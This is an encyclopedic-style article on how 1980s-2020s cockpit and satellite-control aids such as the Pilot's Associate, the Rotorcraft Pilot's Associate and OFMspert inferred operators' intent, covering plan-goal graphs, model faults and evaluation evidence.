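# Inferring Pilot Intent in Cockpit Decision Aids

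## Why a cockpit aid would need to infer intent

Intent inference means working out a person's current goals and plans from their actions and situation, so that they don't have to state them. From the mid-1980s, engineers tried to build it into aids for pilots so that the aids could choose what to display, notice mistakes and take over routine tasks. The best-known attempts are the Pilot's Associate, which the US Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded for single-seat fighters, and the US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, for attack and scout helicopters. An "associate" was meant to behave like a capable junior crew member, helping with a broad range of tasks and taking initiative but usually following the human's lead. In *From Associate Systems to Augmented Cognition*, Miller and Dorneich (2006) counted more than 15 major programmes in at least five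 countries that had tried to apply the idea, and conservatively estimated their total cost at $240 million.

*User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller, 1999) gives an example from the helicopter programme. A crew is flying towards an area it has orders to reconnoitre when the pilot suddenly begins evasive manoeuvres, a weapon swings round and somebody starts talking on the radio. The aircraft's sensors report no enemy, but sensors of the time could miss small-arms fire. One module of the aid, the Crew Intent Estimator, was therefore meant to compare the crew's behaviour with stored templates and infer from a match that the helicopter was in contact with an undetected enemy.

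That conclusion changed what the crew's displays showed. Each crew member had three screens, which during contact would generally show a sensor page, a tactical map and a flight page. Threat symbols replaced navigation symbols on the map, and the map zoomed in on the threat. If the estimator then inferred that the crew meant to attack, a weapons page could replace the copilot's flight page. The whole example mission takes about two minutes. But the same hard turn might have been the first move of an attack, an attempt to slip past the threat and carry on, or just a turn to follow a valley, and the crew would need different displays for each.

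### Actions, plans and goals

An action here is something the aircraft can register, such as a switch press, a movement of the stick or a spoken command. A goal is a situation the pilot wants to bring about, such as reaching the target area unseen, and a plan is a way of achieving it. In artificial intelligence, plan recognition is the general problem of finding the plan that best explains a sequence of observed actions. Intent inference applies plan recognition to a person at the controls, and also uses the state of the aircraft and its surroundings as evidence. Bell and Wise (2001), in *Crew intent-inference*, define it as the analysis of an operator's actions to identify the possible goals behind them. They extend it to crews by using individual actions to infer the team's goal, which then helps predict what each member will do and need to know.

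One action usually fits several plans, which is why the word "possible" matters in that definition. *A Performance Modelling Approach to Intelligent Decision Support Systems*, by McCoy and Boys, explains how an aid could narrow down the plans. The two worked at McDonnell Aircraft and Texas Instruments, whose joint team was designing a pilot interface for the Pilot's Associate. Designers already used simulations of pilots to predict workload. In such a simulation, a situation creates demands, which lead to a plan, then a procedure, then behaviour. McCoy and Boys proposed reversing this sequence. The aid would match observed behaviour to a procedure, then infer the procedure's purpose, the demands it meets, and finally the situation that must have created those demands. It could check the whole chain of inferences by comparing that situation with what its other modules report.

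One example is a pilot who opens the "Systems" menu. The aid can infer from that action alone only that the pilot wants something on the menu. If there have also been signs of engine trouble that the pilot would have noticed, the aid can infer that he wants the detailed engine display.

McCoy and Boys list several possible explanations for a pilot action that fits no plan the system holds. The aid may have been tracking the wrong procedure, or the pilot may have begun a new one alongside it. The pilot may have skipped a step, done the wrong thing, or failed to understand the situation. A further possibility, not on their list, is that the designers never modelled what the pilot is doing. Much of the difficulty of intent inference lies in telling these explanations apart, because the action alone isn't enough to identify the right one.

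All this assumes that behaviour has a purpose unless it is a mistake, and that someone can write down pilots' procedures in advance. Military flying suits these assumptions fairly well. Miller points out that the Army works out its procedures exhaustively, from broad strategy down to specific missions, and trains its pilots in them.

Some aids use physiological sensors to detect that an operator is overloaded, tired or bored. Miller and Dorneich explain that the American associates instead deduced intent from the mission plan and the aircraft's functions. An aid can't infer what the pilot is trying to do from a high workload reading, and heavy mental effort is normal in some tasks. Miller and Dorneich also describe how a system that monitors only workload can fail. When automation takes over part of a hard task, the operator's measured workload falls, so the system hands the task back while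 it is still too hard.

Inferring intent also differs from planning what the pilot ought to do. A route planner computes a good route, while intent inference has to identify the route the pilot is trying to fly, even when it is a poor one. The two draw on much the same knowledge, and *GT-CATS* (Callantine, Mitchell and Palmer, 1999), a report on software that tracked how airline pilots used their autopilots, calls for one model that can both generate expectations of what the operator should do next and interpret what the operator did. An aid with only the expectations would have to treat every departure from its own plan as an error.

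### Why commands were not enough

The obvious alternative to inferring intent is to let the pilot say what he wants, which is roughly how the Pilot's Associate began. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), the plan that launched the programme, describes combat pilots overwhelmed by incoming data and by the dozens of switches, buttons and knobs on their control handles. It proposed a set of expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human experts) with a speech interface. The associate would take the initiative "when prearranged". Each pilot would train his own associate, for instance by instructing it to reconfigure the aircraft to a control sensitivity he preferred if combat damaged a wing. The section on the Pilot's Associate doesn't mention inferring the pilot's intentions, although the battle-management project in the same plan does call for hypotheses about the enemy's.

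Inference wasn't an obvious requirement from the start, and designers had to argue for it. Their main argument was that pilots had too little time to tell an aid what they intended. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Toward the Totally Integrated Airplane*, General Ronald W. Yates, who managed the F-16 programme, said of the pilot faced with compressed, real-time information, "Often, he doesn't know what to do first." A pilot in that state would struggle to brief a computer, and in a single-seat fighter nobody else can do it. McCoy and Boys likewise argued that the pilot has little time to teach the aid enough about his needs to make it useful.

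They wanted to keep commands. Their design took intent from simple commands, complex commands that the aid would break down into steps, and inference. One of their complex commands is "fence check," a short phrase that sets off a sequence of activities. Inference was meant to supply what the pilot had not said, and to let him specify that something should happen without specifying how.

The aid's architecture was another reason to infer intent. *The Pilot's Associate* (1987) describes the aid as "a network of cooperating expert systems". *Pilot's Associate* (Banks and Lizza, 1991) lists one subsystem for assessing the outside world, one for assessing the aircraft's own systems, one for planning tactics, one for planning the mission, and an interface connecting them all to the pilot. Each part could do its job better with information about the pilot's aims. Without a shared account of those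 aims, the pilot would have had to tell each part separately or put up with conflicting advice.

A more general version of the argument uses a distinction that Funk and Miller's *User Acceptance and Plan Recognition* takes from Reinhard Oppermann's 1994 work, between adaptable systems, which users change, and adaptive systems, which change themselves. Oppermann found that people with adaptable systems typically use only a small fraction of the available adjustments and often make do with a poor configuration, because learning and setting the options takes work. An adaptive system that can infer what the user needs would seem to remove that work.

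Funk and Miller, who had experience of both associate programmes, thought this left out what they call unpredictability. Once the automation decides on the changes, it will sometimes act in ways the user didn't expect or want, even when its choice is technically right. They argue that any given amount of adaptation requires work from the user, unpredictability, or some mixture of the two. They thought a system that must adapt to complex situations probably couldn't both lower the user's workload and be perfectly predictable. If they are right, better inference can reduce the surprises but can't eliminate them.

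### Four uses, and the price of a wrong guess

Choosing what information to display is the use of inferred intent that needs the least authority. Operators need different information depending on the plan they are pursuing, so an aid that knows the plan can show them the right pages and symbols. If the aid guesses wrong, it hides information they need. In the helicopter example, a crew that means to fly on past the threat could lose the navigation symbols it is steering by. Someone then has to notice that the symbols are missing and restore them, which is harder under fire than on a quiet day. Pilots who flew the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate in a simulator reported that it sometimes inferred intentions they did not have, but they tolerated these false positives.

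Detecting errors requires inferring intent more reliably, because an action is a mistake only relative to what the person was trying to do. Callantine and colleagues describe an early aid by Hammer, Rouse and Rouse that stored flight procedures as a hierarchy of scripts. It classified crew actions as correct, omitted or matching no script, and dimmed each step on a display once the crew had done it. Its designers ran it on simulator recordings of four two-person crews in one normal flight and two emergencies. The aid detected procedural errors and virtually eliminated them compared with paper checklists. Four crews is a small sample, and checklists are about the easiest case because the correct order is already written down.

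When a pilot departs from the checklist, an aid can repeatedly warn about a deliberate change of plan, or treat a real blunder as a new plan and give no warning. McCoy and Boys also envisaged that, depending on the level of automation, the aid might perform a skipped step itself. It could then carry out a step that the pilot had left out on purpose.

An inferred intention can also coordinate planners. The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate had six, for routes, survivability, communications, sensors, attack and reconnaissance, and all of them suggested ways to reach the goals in a shared model of the mission. Because they share these goals, their advice fits together whether or not the inferred goal is right. Their agreement can therefore look like confirmation of a wrong goal, even though it all rests on a single inference.

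A wrong inference can do the most harm when the aid allocates tasks. Miller gives the example of a spot report, the message a crew sends about an enemy it has found. The pilots could authorise the aid to consider leaving the report to the copilot, preparing it for the copilot's approval, or sending it without approval. A wrong report is more serious than a wrong display because it goes to people outside the cockpit, who may act on it. Miller and Dorneich write that associates could also act on sensors, flight controls and even weapons with the operator's permission, and that designers generally had pilots authorise this on the ground before the mission. The 1998 simulations of the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate did not test task allocation, for lack of time and money.

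### From the Pilot's Associate to the 2020s

Miller and Dorneich trace the idea of an associate to John Reising's work in 1978. They date the two Pilot's Associate contracts to 1985, though they also quote Banks and Lizza, who say the programme began in February 1986. Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas each received a contract worth about $40 million, and by 1991 both teams had demonstrated a full mission in simulation.

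Meanwhile, a group at Georgia Tech was working on the same problem. In 1986 it built OFMspert, which used a network of operators' functions and tasks to interpret the actions of people controlling a NASA satellite ground system. That work led to the Crew Activity Tracking System (GT-CATS), which by 1999 was following pilots' use of autopilot modes in a simulated Boeing 757/767. Callantine and colleagues note that their domains were much more benign than air combat, which let them design and evaluate one idea at a time.

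European programmes, including France's Copilote Electronique, ran at the same time as the American ones. Germany's Cockpit Assistant System (CASSY), designed for airline pilots, reportedly passed a feasibility test in flight. Britain's Cognitive Cockpit added sensors for the pilot's physiological state, which the American associates had mostly left out because the technology wasn't ready.

The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate cost nearly $80 million, about as much as the two Pilot's Associate contracts together. Miller and Dorneich date the award to 1995, but the contract number in Miller's paper suggests 1993. The program ended in 1999 after a year of flight tests in a modified Apache Longbow. In 2006, Miller and Dorneich wrote, citing the contractor ISX, that associate technology was going into the F-22 fighter. They count Microsoft's Office Assistant, the paperclip "Clippy", as the most widely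 deployed relative of these systems, although its developers had little or no contact with the cockpit work.

More recent projects have changed the method more than the aim. *Concept of a Goal and Plan Recognition System for Adaptive Pilot Assistance* (2023) concerns helicopter crews who operate together with uncrewed aircraft. It addresses an old weakness of aids that depend on a predefined plan, which stop being useful when events make that plan obsolete. The proposed system would use planning methods to work out which plan the pilot could now be following. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) describes VIPR, an AI co-pilot for air combat. Its developers say it develops something like a structured understanding of the pilot's "intentions and beliefs", which would be much more ambitious than matching templates. VIPR also uses neural networks to predict what the adversary will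 do.

### Kinds of evidence

How well intent inference works is hard to establish from public sources. Callantine and colleagues observed in 1999 that the existing data were classified, proprietary, or drawn from tasks simpler than managing an airliner's autopilot. People who had built the systems, including Miller, produced much of what was published.

The most direct test of an inference is to compare the computer's interpretation of an action with the operator's own explanation. People can misremember their reasons or revise them afterwards, but no other method checks whether the aid found the right reason. An easier test is to have pilots fly and count how many of their actions the software predicted or could explain. A high count shows that the model covers what pilots do, but it is weaker evidence that the explanations are correct, since a sufficiently permissive model can explain almost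 anything.

Trials of a complete aid show whether crews perform better, feel their workload is lower and leave the aid switched on, but they are a poor way to measure what intent inference contributes. Miller concedes that neither pilots nor experimenters could easily separate the benefits of display management from those of the rest of the aid.

Accidents and incidents in service have the realism that simulators lack, and they show what happens when automation acts against its crew's intentions. But conventional cockpit automation doesn't take the operator's goals into account, so these events can't show how accurate an inference would have been. Experiments on acceptance can provide better evidence of causes, because the experimenter can hold an aid's accuracy fixed and vary how much it explains or asks. However, they usually achieve that control by using a task much simpler than flying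 in combat.

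## The plan-goal graph of the Pilot's Associate

The Pilot's Associate inferred intent with a plan-goal graph, a network that links actions to the plans they may serve and plans to their possible goals. Engineers wrote the graph by hand, and it belonged to one of the aid's five subsystems. Banks and Lizza divide the subsystems into two assessors, two planners and an interface. The tactics planner responded to immediate threats, while the mission planner dealt with their effects on the plan the pilot had brought from his briefing. The pilot-vehicle interface connected the other four subsystems to the pilot and interpreted his actions.

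Contractor teams from Lockheed and McDonnell worked separately on the programme. Lizza, Banks and Whelan, three officers at the Air Force's Wright Laboratory, describe its first phase in AGARD's *Machine Intelligence for Aerospace Electronic Systems* (1991), the proceedings of a NATO symposium. The programme began by exploring artificial intelligence with no limit on computing power. DARPA later redirected it towards processors that an existing or planned aircraft could carry, and its managers no longer cared whether a technique counted as artificial intelligence. McDonnell's team concentrated on attacking ground targets and built its interface around a network of tasks. The plan-goal graph very probably belonged to the Lockheed team, since that team worked on air combat and the graph's builders tested it on a mission to protect bombers from enemy fighters.

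*Assessing the Impact of Modeling Limits on Intelligent Systems*, a 1990 report for NASA by Rouse and Hammer, explains how the graph worked. They wrote it at Search Technology, a Georgia company that had built knowledge bases for the interface. They refer readers to *An Architecture for Intelligent Interfaces*, a 1988 paper by Rouse, Geddes and Curry, for the interface's overall design.

### What the interpreter fed

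The intent interpreter tracked which plans and goals were active, meaning the ones the pilot appeared to be pursuing. If the pilot accepted an evasive manoeuvre proposed by the tactics planner, it became an active plan without any inference. Otherwise, the interpreter had to infer the plan from the pilot's actions.

This mixture made the quality of the inference hard to judge. Rouse and Hammer found that the planners and the interpreter tended to mask each other's limitations. They wanted to run the interface with the planners disconnected, but couldn't with the recordings they had.

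The interface's display selection function used the active plans to determine what the pilot needed to see. An error monitor handled actions that made no sense. Another function, adaptive aiding, determined whether to give a task to the automation. McCoy and Boys's description of the McDonnell design lists the pilot's intentions, his workload and the state of the mission among the things adaptive aiding should respond to.

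The rest of the aid was also meant to receive the inferred goals. In the version McDonnell demonstrated in 1989, all the subsystems shared goals that either came from events, such as a radio message redirecting the aircraft to a new target, or were inferred from what the pilot did in the cockpit.

### Three kinds of link

Rouse and Hammer use the broader term "concept graph" for the whole structure. Its nodes are actions, plans, goals and information requirements, and each node can include details. For example, the node for a normal landing includes the destination airport, and the node for a threat's range includes how precisely the pilot needs to know it. A link between two nodes is usually a production rule, an if-then statement that changes a node or creates a new copy of one when certain conditions hold.

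An interpretation link runs from an action, plan or goal up to a higher plan or goal that could explain it. Raising the landing gear has four of these links, because the graph contains four reasons for doing it.

An exclusion link joins two plans or goals that can't sensibly be active together. A pilot can't make a normal landing and a low-thrust landing at once, so when one becomes active, the other must become inactive.

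An information-need link joins a plan to something the pilot must know to carry it out. For a normal landing, that could include an airport map and the airport's radio and navigation frequencies.

### From an action to a goal

The search for an explanation starts at the bottom of the graph and goes like this:

1. The interface registers an action, such as a movement of the landing-gear control.
2. The search follows the interpretation links up from that action. The rule on each link tests the situation, for instance the aircraft's airspeed or its distance from the runway.
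3. Where a rule's conditions hold, the search arrives at a plan that is already active or that could now become active.
4. From that plan it climbs to a goal, from the goal to a larger plan, and so on upward.
5. It stops at the first plan or goal that is already active. The action now has an explanation, because it serves something the pilot was already trying to do.

Suppose a pilot has been trying to land, so landing is an active goal. He opens the throttle, begins to climb and raises the gear. The conditions for a go-around hold, and the search reaches that plan. Rouse and Hammer's published fragment of the graph stops at this level. But a pilot goes around to try the landing again, so the search would presumably continue up to the goal of landing, find it active and stop.

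Only the rules choose between plans. Rouse and Hammer describe no probabilities for ranking the explanations when the conditions of two rules hold at once, and they name non-unique explanations as a basic hazard of models like this one. Stopping the search at the first active goal works well while a pilot is continuing his mission, since most of his actions will serve goals the system already has. It would work less well when he changes his mind, because if his first new action also fits the old goal, the search can attach it to that goal and stop.

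The graph also handled the start of a plan better than its end. When a new plan became active, the exclusion links removed any plan that was incompatible with it. But people often just stop pursuing a plan, without starting another that excludes it. With only the exclusion links, such a plan would stay active and keep taking up space on the pilot's screens. Rouse and Hammer say that the interpreter needed another mechanism for these cases, and that adding one could mean changing the inference code, which was much harder than editing the graph.

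### Why did he raise the landing gear?

Rouse and Hammer work through a small example in which the knowledge base only has to decide whether the pilot's use of the landing gear is sensible. Its main inputs are the position he has commanded, the gear's actual position and the indicator that shows whether the gear has locked. It also has readings from the hydraulic system, the state of the engines and fuel, and the aircraft's position relative to the runway. If he raises the gear, the graph offers these explanations:

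| Plan | What the pilot is doing | What would select it |
|---|---|---|
| Climb | Continuing after take-off | The aircraft has just left the runway |
| Go-around | Rejecting a landing and circling for another try | The aircraft was about to land, and is now accelerating and climbing over the runway |
| Gear cycle | Retracting the gear so as to lower it again | He has lowered the gear, but it doesn't show as locked |
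| Gear-up landing | Landing on the aircraft's underside | At most one of the three gear legs works, even after several attempts |

Rouse and Hammer state the condition for a gear-up landing as a rule. The conditions for the other three follow from how they define the plans.

The pilot needs different help under each explanation. A pilot who is cycling the gear needs to know about hydraulic pressure and the lock indicators, while one who is going around needs to climb away from the ground and would not want a page about hydraulics.

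The interpreter also cannot rely on the landing gear alone to recognise a go-around. A pilot ordinarily raises the gear to reduce drag, but he may leave it down if it was hard to lock or he had to blow it down with the emergency bottle of compressed air. The interpreter then has to recognise the go-around from other evidence.

The position of the landing gear is just as ambiguous. A pilot may lower it early because the hydraulic system is starting to fail and might not be able to lower it later. He may lower it very late because the engines are damaged and the aircraft couldn't climb away from the runway again with the gear down, so lowering it commits him to landing. Or he may leave it down after take-off because the hydraulics have failed and he means to land again immediately. If he then exceeds the speed limit for flying with the gear down, his error is flying too fast, but an aid that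 had assumed an ordinary climb would tell him that he had forgotten to retract the gear.

Sometimes the evidence needed to identify the pilot's plan comes too late. Suppose the landing gear failed to lock, and the pilot retracted it and is now lowering it again. This is part of a normal landing if the gear locks, but he is still cycling the gear if it doesn't. The gear takes a few seconds to come down and lock, so no one, including the pilot, can know which it is when he acts.

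One solution Rouse and Hammer suggest is to delete the link from lowering the gear to the gear-cycle plan. The interpreter would then always treat lowering the gear as part of some kind of landing. The gear-cycle plan would cover only the retraction, and they remark that it should probably have been named "retract-and-retry" from the start. The inference depends entirely on the links into and out of a plan, not on the name engineers give it.

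Another of their examples concerns how finely to divide plans. Suppose an engineer adds a plan for a noise-abatement climb, which pilots fly to spare people near an airport. As far as Rouse and Hammer know, raising the gear is no different in this climb than in a normal one. They propose that the engineer's software should detect this and suggest a single climb plan, with an extra detail for whether noise procedures apply. This is sensible, but the interpreter would have to get that detail from some other source.

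### Four ways for the graph to be wrong

No model captures everything about what it represents, and Rouse and Hammer treat this limit as permanent. They sort a model's faults into four types, each with its own repair.

An *incomplete* model lacks a relationship it needs. The example graph has no plan for an arrested landing, in which a hook on the aircraft catches a wire that stops it in a short distance. Pilots land this way when the aircraft is overweight or its brakes are weak. Without this plan, an interpreter would probably classify the approach as a normal landing and choose displays to match. Adding the plan and its links would fix the model.

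The model may also be incomplete in a subtler way, by omitting the circuit of the light that shows whether the landing gear has locked. A failed sensor then looks the same as an unlocked gear, and the system will conclude with complete confidence that the gear is unlocked. The pilot may know that it is locked, perhaps because he has flown past the control tower and asked somebody to look. Rouse and Hammer would let the aid display a message here, as long as it didn't imply that he had made a mistake.

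An *inaccurate* model has the right structure but the wrong numbers. For example, the link from lowering the gear to a normal landing might require the aircraft to be below 2,000 feet and its vertical speed to be under some limit. If pilots also routinely lower the gear at higher altitudes, a pilot who does so at 2,300 feet on a long approach doesn't meet the altitude condition, so the landing plan doesn't become active and its displays don't appear. Unless another plan accounts for the action, the system sends it to the error monitor, even though the pilot has done nothing unusual. To fix this, an engineer only has to correct the altitude limit.

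Changing the number won't help if altitude is the wrong thing to measure, in which case the model is *incompatible* with its task. Rouse and Hammer give the example of landing on a plateau. An aircraft approaching over lower country may be thousands of feet above the ground until it crosses the edge, when it is nearly at the runway. Distance from the runway or position relative to the radio beams that guide an approach would be a better test. Engineers can't necessarily find the better variable by asking pilots, because the variables pilots mention when explaining a decision are not always the best ones for a rule.

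An *incorrect* model misrepresents its subject altogether, and engineers have to replace it. Rouse and Hammer give the example of a rule for recognising a low-thrust landing, in which a pilot who is short of thrust approaches at higher speed and lowers the gear only after committing himself to land. The obvious rule, which looks for a damaged engine, is wrong because it tests whether the pilot ought to be making a low-thrust landing, while the interpreter has to establish whether he is making one. That rule would still be easy to write, since the Pilot's Associate already had a subsystem reporting on the engines.

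Rouse and Hammer also list faults in a model's inputs and outputs. For instance, fighters can land on stretches of highway in some areas, but an aid that has no record of where those stretches are can't recognise such a landing, however good its rules are.

### What he is doing and what he should do

A planner needs data on engine damage to recommend a low-thrust landing, but an interpreter needs data on how much thrust the pilot is using to recognise one. Engine damage and low thrust usually occur together, so an interpreter rule that wrongly checks for damage is easy to miss in testing. That rule fails when a pilot with healthy engines practises a low-thrust landing, while a rule based on thrust identifies the landing correctly.

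The opposite case seems more dangerous. Suppose an engine is failing and the pilot, who hasn't noticed, begins an ordinary landing. A rule based on engine damage would record that he was making a low-thrust landing, because that is what he should have been doing. The aid's error monitor would then have no mistake to detect, even though the pilot needed a warning.

An interpreter can still consider the condition of the engines. When the pilot in McCoy and Boys's example opens the "Systems" menu, earlier engine trouble helps the aid choose between possible reasons for that action, but only because he probably knows about the trouble. The faulty landing rule doesn't check what the pilot is likely to know or how he is flying the approach.

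### Getting pilots' knowledge into the graph

Rouse and Hammer report that the engineers designed the graph's structure before they had collected much knowledge to put in it. Pilots then filled in paper forms that followed this structure. Afterwards, the engineers made many changes to get the software to perform adequately, but they rarely asked the pilots whether the changes made sense. The final graph therefore contained many judgements about flying that no pilot had checked.

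Even careful questioning could go wrong. Pilots tended to describe events and detailed examples when the engineers wanted goals and plans, and they answered even bad questions. Rouse and Hammer give the example of a radar blip that turns out to be two aircraft flying close together. An engineer might ask at what range the aid should tell the pilot about this, and would probably get a number. That number would go into the knowledge base as a fixed threshold, although the pilot's real rule depends on intent, that is, on whether he is attacking those aircraft or they are attacking him.

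Rouse and Hammer worried less about differences between individual pilots. Some pilots like a head-up display (the transparent screen in front of the windscreen) full of symbols and some want as few as possible. Neither group can explain why, so engineers have no basis for a rule. Rouse and Hammer, who had built the system, regarded most other disagreements as trivial, such as whether a message should give a distant threat's exact range or just report it as out of range. Their view concerned what pilots want to see, which is easier to settle than what pilots are trying to do.

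### What an active plan set off

Display selection was the most developed use of the graph. Once a plan was active, its information-need links identified what the pilot needed to know, and the interface searched for displays that could show it. The knowledge base held more than 500 information requirements, each with five to ten adjustable details. Norman Geddes, one of the interface's designers, later worked with Valerie Shalin on how to determine such requirements. In *Methods and Principles for Determining Task Dependent Interface Content*, they use the example of the Doppler notch, in which a pilot turns across an enemy radar's line of sight to make his aircraft hard for the radar to distinguish from the ground behind it. They represent the plan as events and separately set out the information it requires.

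Some displays didn't depend on the active plans. If an engine's compressor stalled or its afterburner went out, a separate set of small modules chose a display based on the state of the aircraft, the pilot and the surroundings. These modules were rarely more than 50 lines long, and engineers could correct them without much trouble. Plan-based displays were harder to repair. When one was wrong, the fault might lie in the link from the plan to the information, or the system might have attributed the wrong plan to the pilot. If the plan was wrong, the engineer had to trace the links back through the graph to find the faulty rule.

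The inferred plan gave the aid a reason to take over a task. Adaptive aiding could tune a radio or switch on equipment when the situation required it. McCoy and Boys describe how the McDonnell team sorted tasks into those only the pilot could do, those only the computer could do and those either could do. The team divided the last group into tasks the pilot did better, tasks the computer did better and tasks where it made no difference. This classification identified who could do a task, but the aid also had to determine whether the pilot wanted it done at that moment.

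The error monitor handled actions that no plan explained and inactions that made no sense, such as failing to lower the gear before a landing. Rouse and Hammer don't describe how it worked beyond saying that it used its own graph to assess how serious a possible error was. McDonnell's team also designed an error monitor but left it out of the system it demonstrated in 1990.

Judging severity was sensible because an unexplained action may not be a mistake, and some actions are dangerous whatever the reason for them. If a fighter pilot lowers the landing gear at too high a speed, the airflow will tear off the gear doors, which may damage the aircraft. An aid can safely warn about that without knowing the pilot's intent.

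At the NATO symposium in 1991, a French participant asked what the Pilot's Associate would do about a pilot's creativity. The reply was that the pilot was in charge and the aid must not obstruct him. When it lost track of him, it should keep giving what support it could and otherwise "remain quiet and non-intrusive until it has caught up with the situation". This is hard to combine with error monitoring, because the aid would have to recognise that it had lost track of the pilot, and both clever improvisations and mistakes would register as actions it could not explain.

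### The Army's version

The US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate started from the mission plan instead of the pilot's latest action. McDonnell's part of the Air Force programme had already moved in this direction. McDonnell's task network specified when each task was appropriate, how to perform and monitor it, and what to do if something disrupted it. A monitor compared the pilot's actions with the active tasks to see whether those tasks still made sense.

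Miller describes the Army's network as a model of all the tasks a crew could perform in the helicopter and the alternative ways to perform them. A version was prepared for each mission before take-off. In flight, the crew's actions and outside events marked tasks as begun or finished. As long as the crew followed the plan, the aid could track their progress without searching for an explanation of each switch press.

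The Crew Intent Estimator handled cases where the crew departed from the mission plan. It compared their behaviour with the plan and used its templates to recognise other plans. If it inferred that the crew's intentions had changed, it could rewrite the set of active tasks, and the displays would change to match.

This made the ordinary case easier, since a crew on a planned reconnaissance mission is probably doing reconnaissance. But engineers still had to foresee the unusual cases, because a template, like a link in the plan-goal graph, exists only if an engineer has written it. The Army's designers added a small panel that showed each pilot the tasks the aid had inferred and let him replace a wrong one by pressing a button.

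## Operator function models and OFMspert

The operator function model starts from events in the controlled system. Christine Mitchell developed it at Georgia Tech for people who supervise largely automated systems, such as the controllers of NASA's scientific satellites. Much of their work begins with events a computer can detect. If a processor fails while a satellite is transmitting, a trained operator will look for a spare, so software that registers the failure can expect the search before the operator acts. *OFMspert* (Rubin, Jones and Mitchell, 1988), short for "operator function model expert system", used the model as the basis for an associate that could interpret operators' actions.

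### Events, functions and actions

Mitchell (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering Models*, defines the operator function model as a network of finite-state automata. A finite-state automaton is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves to another only when a particular event occurs. In this model, the states are the operator's activities. The events are either changes in the controlled system, such as an equipment failure, or the results of the operator's actions.

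The activities form a hierarchy. The top level consists of functions, which are broad responsibilities such as looking after the satellites now in contact. A function breaks down into subfunctions, a subfunction into tasks, and a task into actions. Actions can be manual, such as typing a command or calling up a display page, or cognitive, such as reading a value or making a decision. Software can't observe the cognitive actions directly.

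In an operator function model, several functions can be active at once because operators switch between jobs. After an event, the model specifies a set of plausible next activities rather than a single one. A single action can also serve more than one task.

The model describes what one could reasonably expect a well-trained, well-motivated operator to do. OFMspert starts from these expectations, but it records the operator's actions separately and checks whether the actions support them. Software that simply treated the expected activities as the operator's intentions would repeat the mistake in Rouse and Hammer's rule for low-thrust landings.

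The expectations were useful even without this check. Mitchell describes a redesign of a NASA satellite workstation that had three monitors and more than a hundred pages of data about the hardware. The new version had two monitors. One used icons to show the rate and quality of the data flow, and the other used the model to select relevant information for replacing failed equipment. In an experiment, the redesign significantly improved performance on a range of measures. It relied on the operator's functions and the state of the system, so it didn't require an explanation for each key press.

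### The satellite control room

Mitchell's group tested OFMspert on GT-MSOCC, a real-time simulation of a control centre at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. *Operator Function Modeling* (Mitchell, 1990) describes the operator's job in detail. The centre served 16 near-Earth satellites and the Space Shuttle, with at most five in contact at a time. For each contact, which lasted about ten minutes, an automatic scheduler connected communication lines, recorders and computers into a network that carried the spacecraft's data to its controllers.

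The operator's default function was to control current missions, which meant watching the data flow and the equipment and replacing anything that failed. Other functions began and ended with particular events:

| What starts the function | What the operator does | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| A request for an unscheduled contact | Checks whether the centre can support it and connects the equipment | The equipment is ready, or the operator can't meet the request |
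| An error message from the automatic scheduler | Finds a substitute for equipment that is unavailable | The substitute is in place, or there isn't one |
| A message that a manually configured contact has finished | Releases the equipment | The equipment is free |
| The operator opens schedule pages when nothing else has called for it | Plans for a known future problem | The operator stops planning |

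Error messages were routine because schedules were often twelve hours old. The scheduler did not account for equipment that had recently failed or that another spacecraft was using.

OFMspert left out the planning and browsing function. No message indicates that an operator has started to think ahead, and Mitchell found this function harder to break down than the others. Classifying every otherwise unexplained action as browsing would have given OFMspert an explanation for every action, including mistakes.

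### How ACTIN interprets an action

The component that infers intent is ACTIN, the Actions Interpreter. It uses a blackboard, a shared data structure on which separate program modules post and revise hypotheses. The blackboard has levels for functions, subfunctions, tasks and actions. The model normally supplies the upper three levels, while the operator's behaviour supplies the actions. ACTIN works like this:

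1. An event occurs in the controlled system. OFMspert retrieves a stored tree of the function, subfunctions and tasks that the event should start, and ACTIN posts it on the blackboard.
2. The operator enters a command or requests a display page. ACTIN posts this on the action level.
3. ACTIN links the action to every current task it could support.
4. If the action fits no current task, ACTIN puts it on a "problems list" and checks whether later actions or events explain it. Occasionally, ACTIN infers a new task or function from actions it can't otherwise explain.
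5. When an event ends a function, or a scheduled check comes due, ACTIN assesses how well the operator's actions supported the function. Callantine and colleagues explain that it checks the order of the actions and whether their details make sense, for instance whether a replacement component was available.
6. ACTIN removes a finished function and its tasks. It keeps an action for as long as that action still has a link to some current task.

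Suppose Application Processor 4, a computer handling one satellite's data, fails during a contact. ACTIN posts a subfunction for the fault, including tasks for finding a replacement and reconfiguring the network. Then a request arrives for an unscheduled contact with another spacecraft, which also needs an application processor. ACTIN posts a second tree, with tasks for finding free equipment and connecting it.

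The operator now opens the schedule for the application processors. They may be looking for a replacement, a processor for the new contact, or both. ACTIN links the page request to both tasks and assumes for now that it serves both. Mitchell acknowledges that this assumption may be false.

Next, the operator responds to the fault with an appropriate command to replace processor 4 with processor 1. Once the replacement is complete, ACTIN can assess whether the operator followed a sensible procedure and whether processor 1 was free, and then remove the tasks for the fault. The page request stays on the blackboard because it is still linked to the new contact.

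Keeping that link may be correct, since the operator could have noticed a second free processor on the same page. But if the operator had forgotten about the new contact, ACTIN would still hold an action that appeared to support it. Mitchell kept information so long because removing it too early could make the software report an error that the operator hadn't made. Keeping it, however, means the software may credit operators with work they haven't done.

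A command can also finish one function and start another. When the operator configures the equipment for the new contact, that command completes the response to the request and begins the control of a current mission. OFMspert therefore schedules the assessment and removal of the old function and the posting of a new tree.

### What starts a hypothesis

Lockheed's Pilot's Associate inferred intent with OPAL (Operator Plan Analysis Logic), a program that used the plan-goal graph. Callantine and colleagues compare OPAL with OFMspert. Both programs generate expectations from the top down, using a hierarchy of activities, and interpret actions from the bottom up. The plan-goal graph came from research in psychology and artificial intelligence on scripts, plans and goals, while Mitchell's model came from engineers' models of how people control machines in discrete steps.

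OPAL begins with the mission's goals and plans, and looks for further plans when the operator does something that the active plans don't explain. OFMspert mostly adds hypotheses when the controlled system changes. This works well in a control room where the system sends a message when a particular job is needed. It would work less well in a fighter, whose pilot may decide to attack or turn back without any event that the aircraft can detect.

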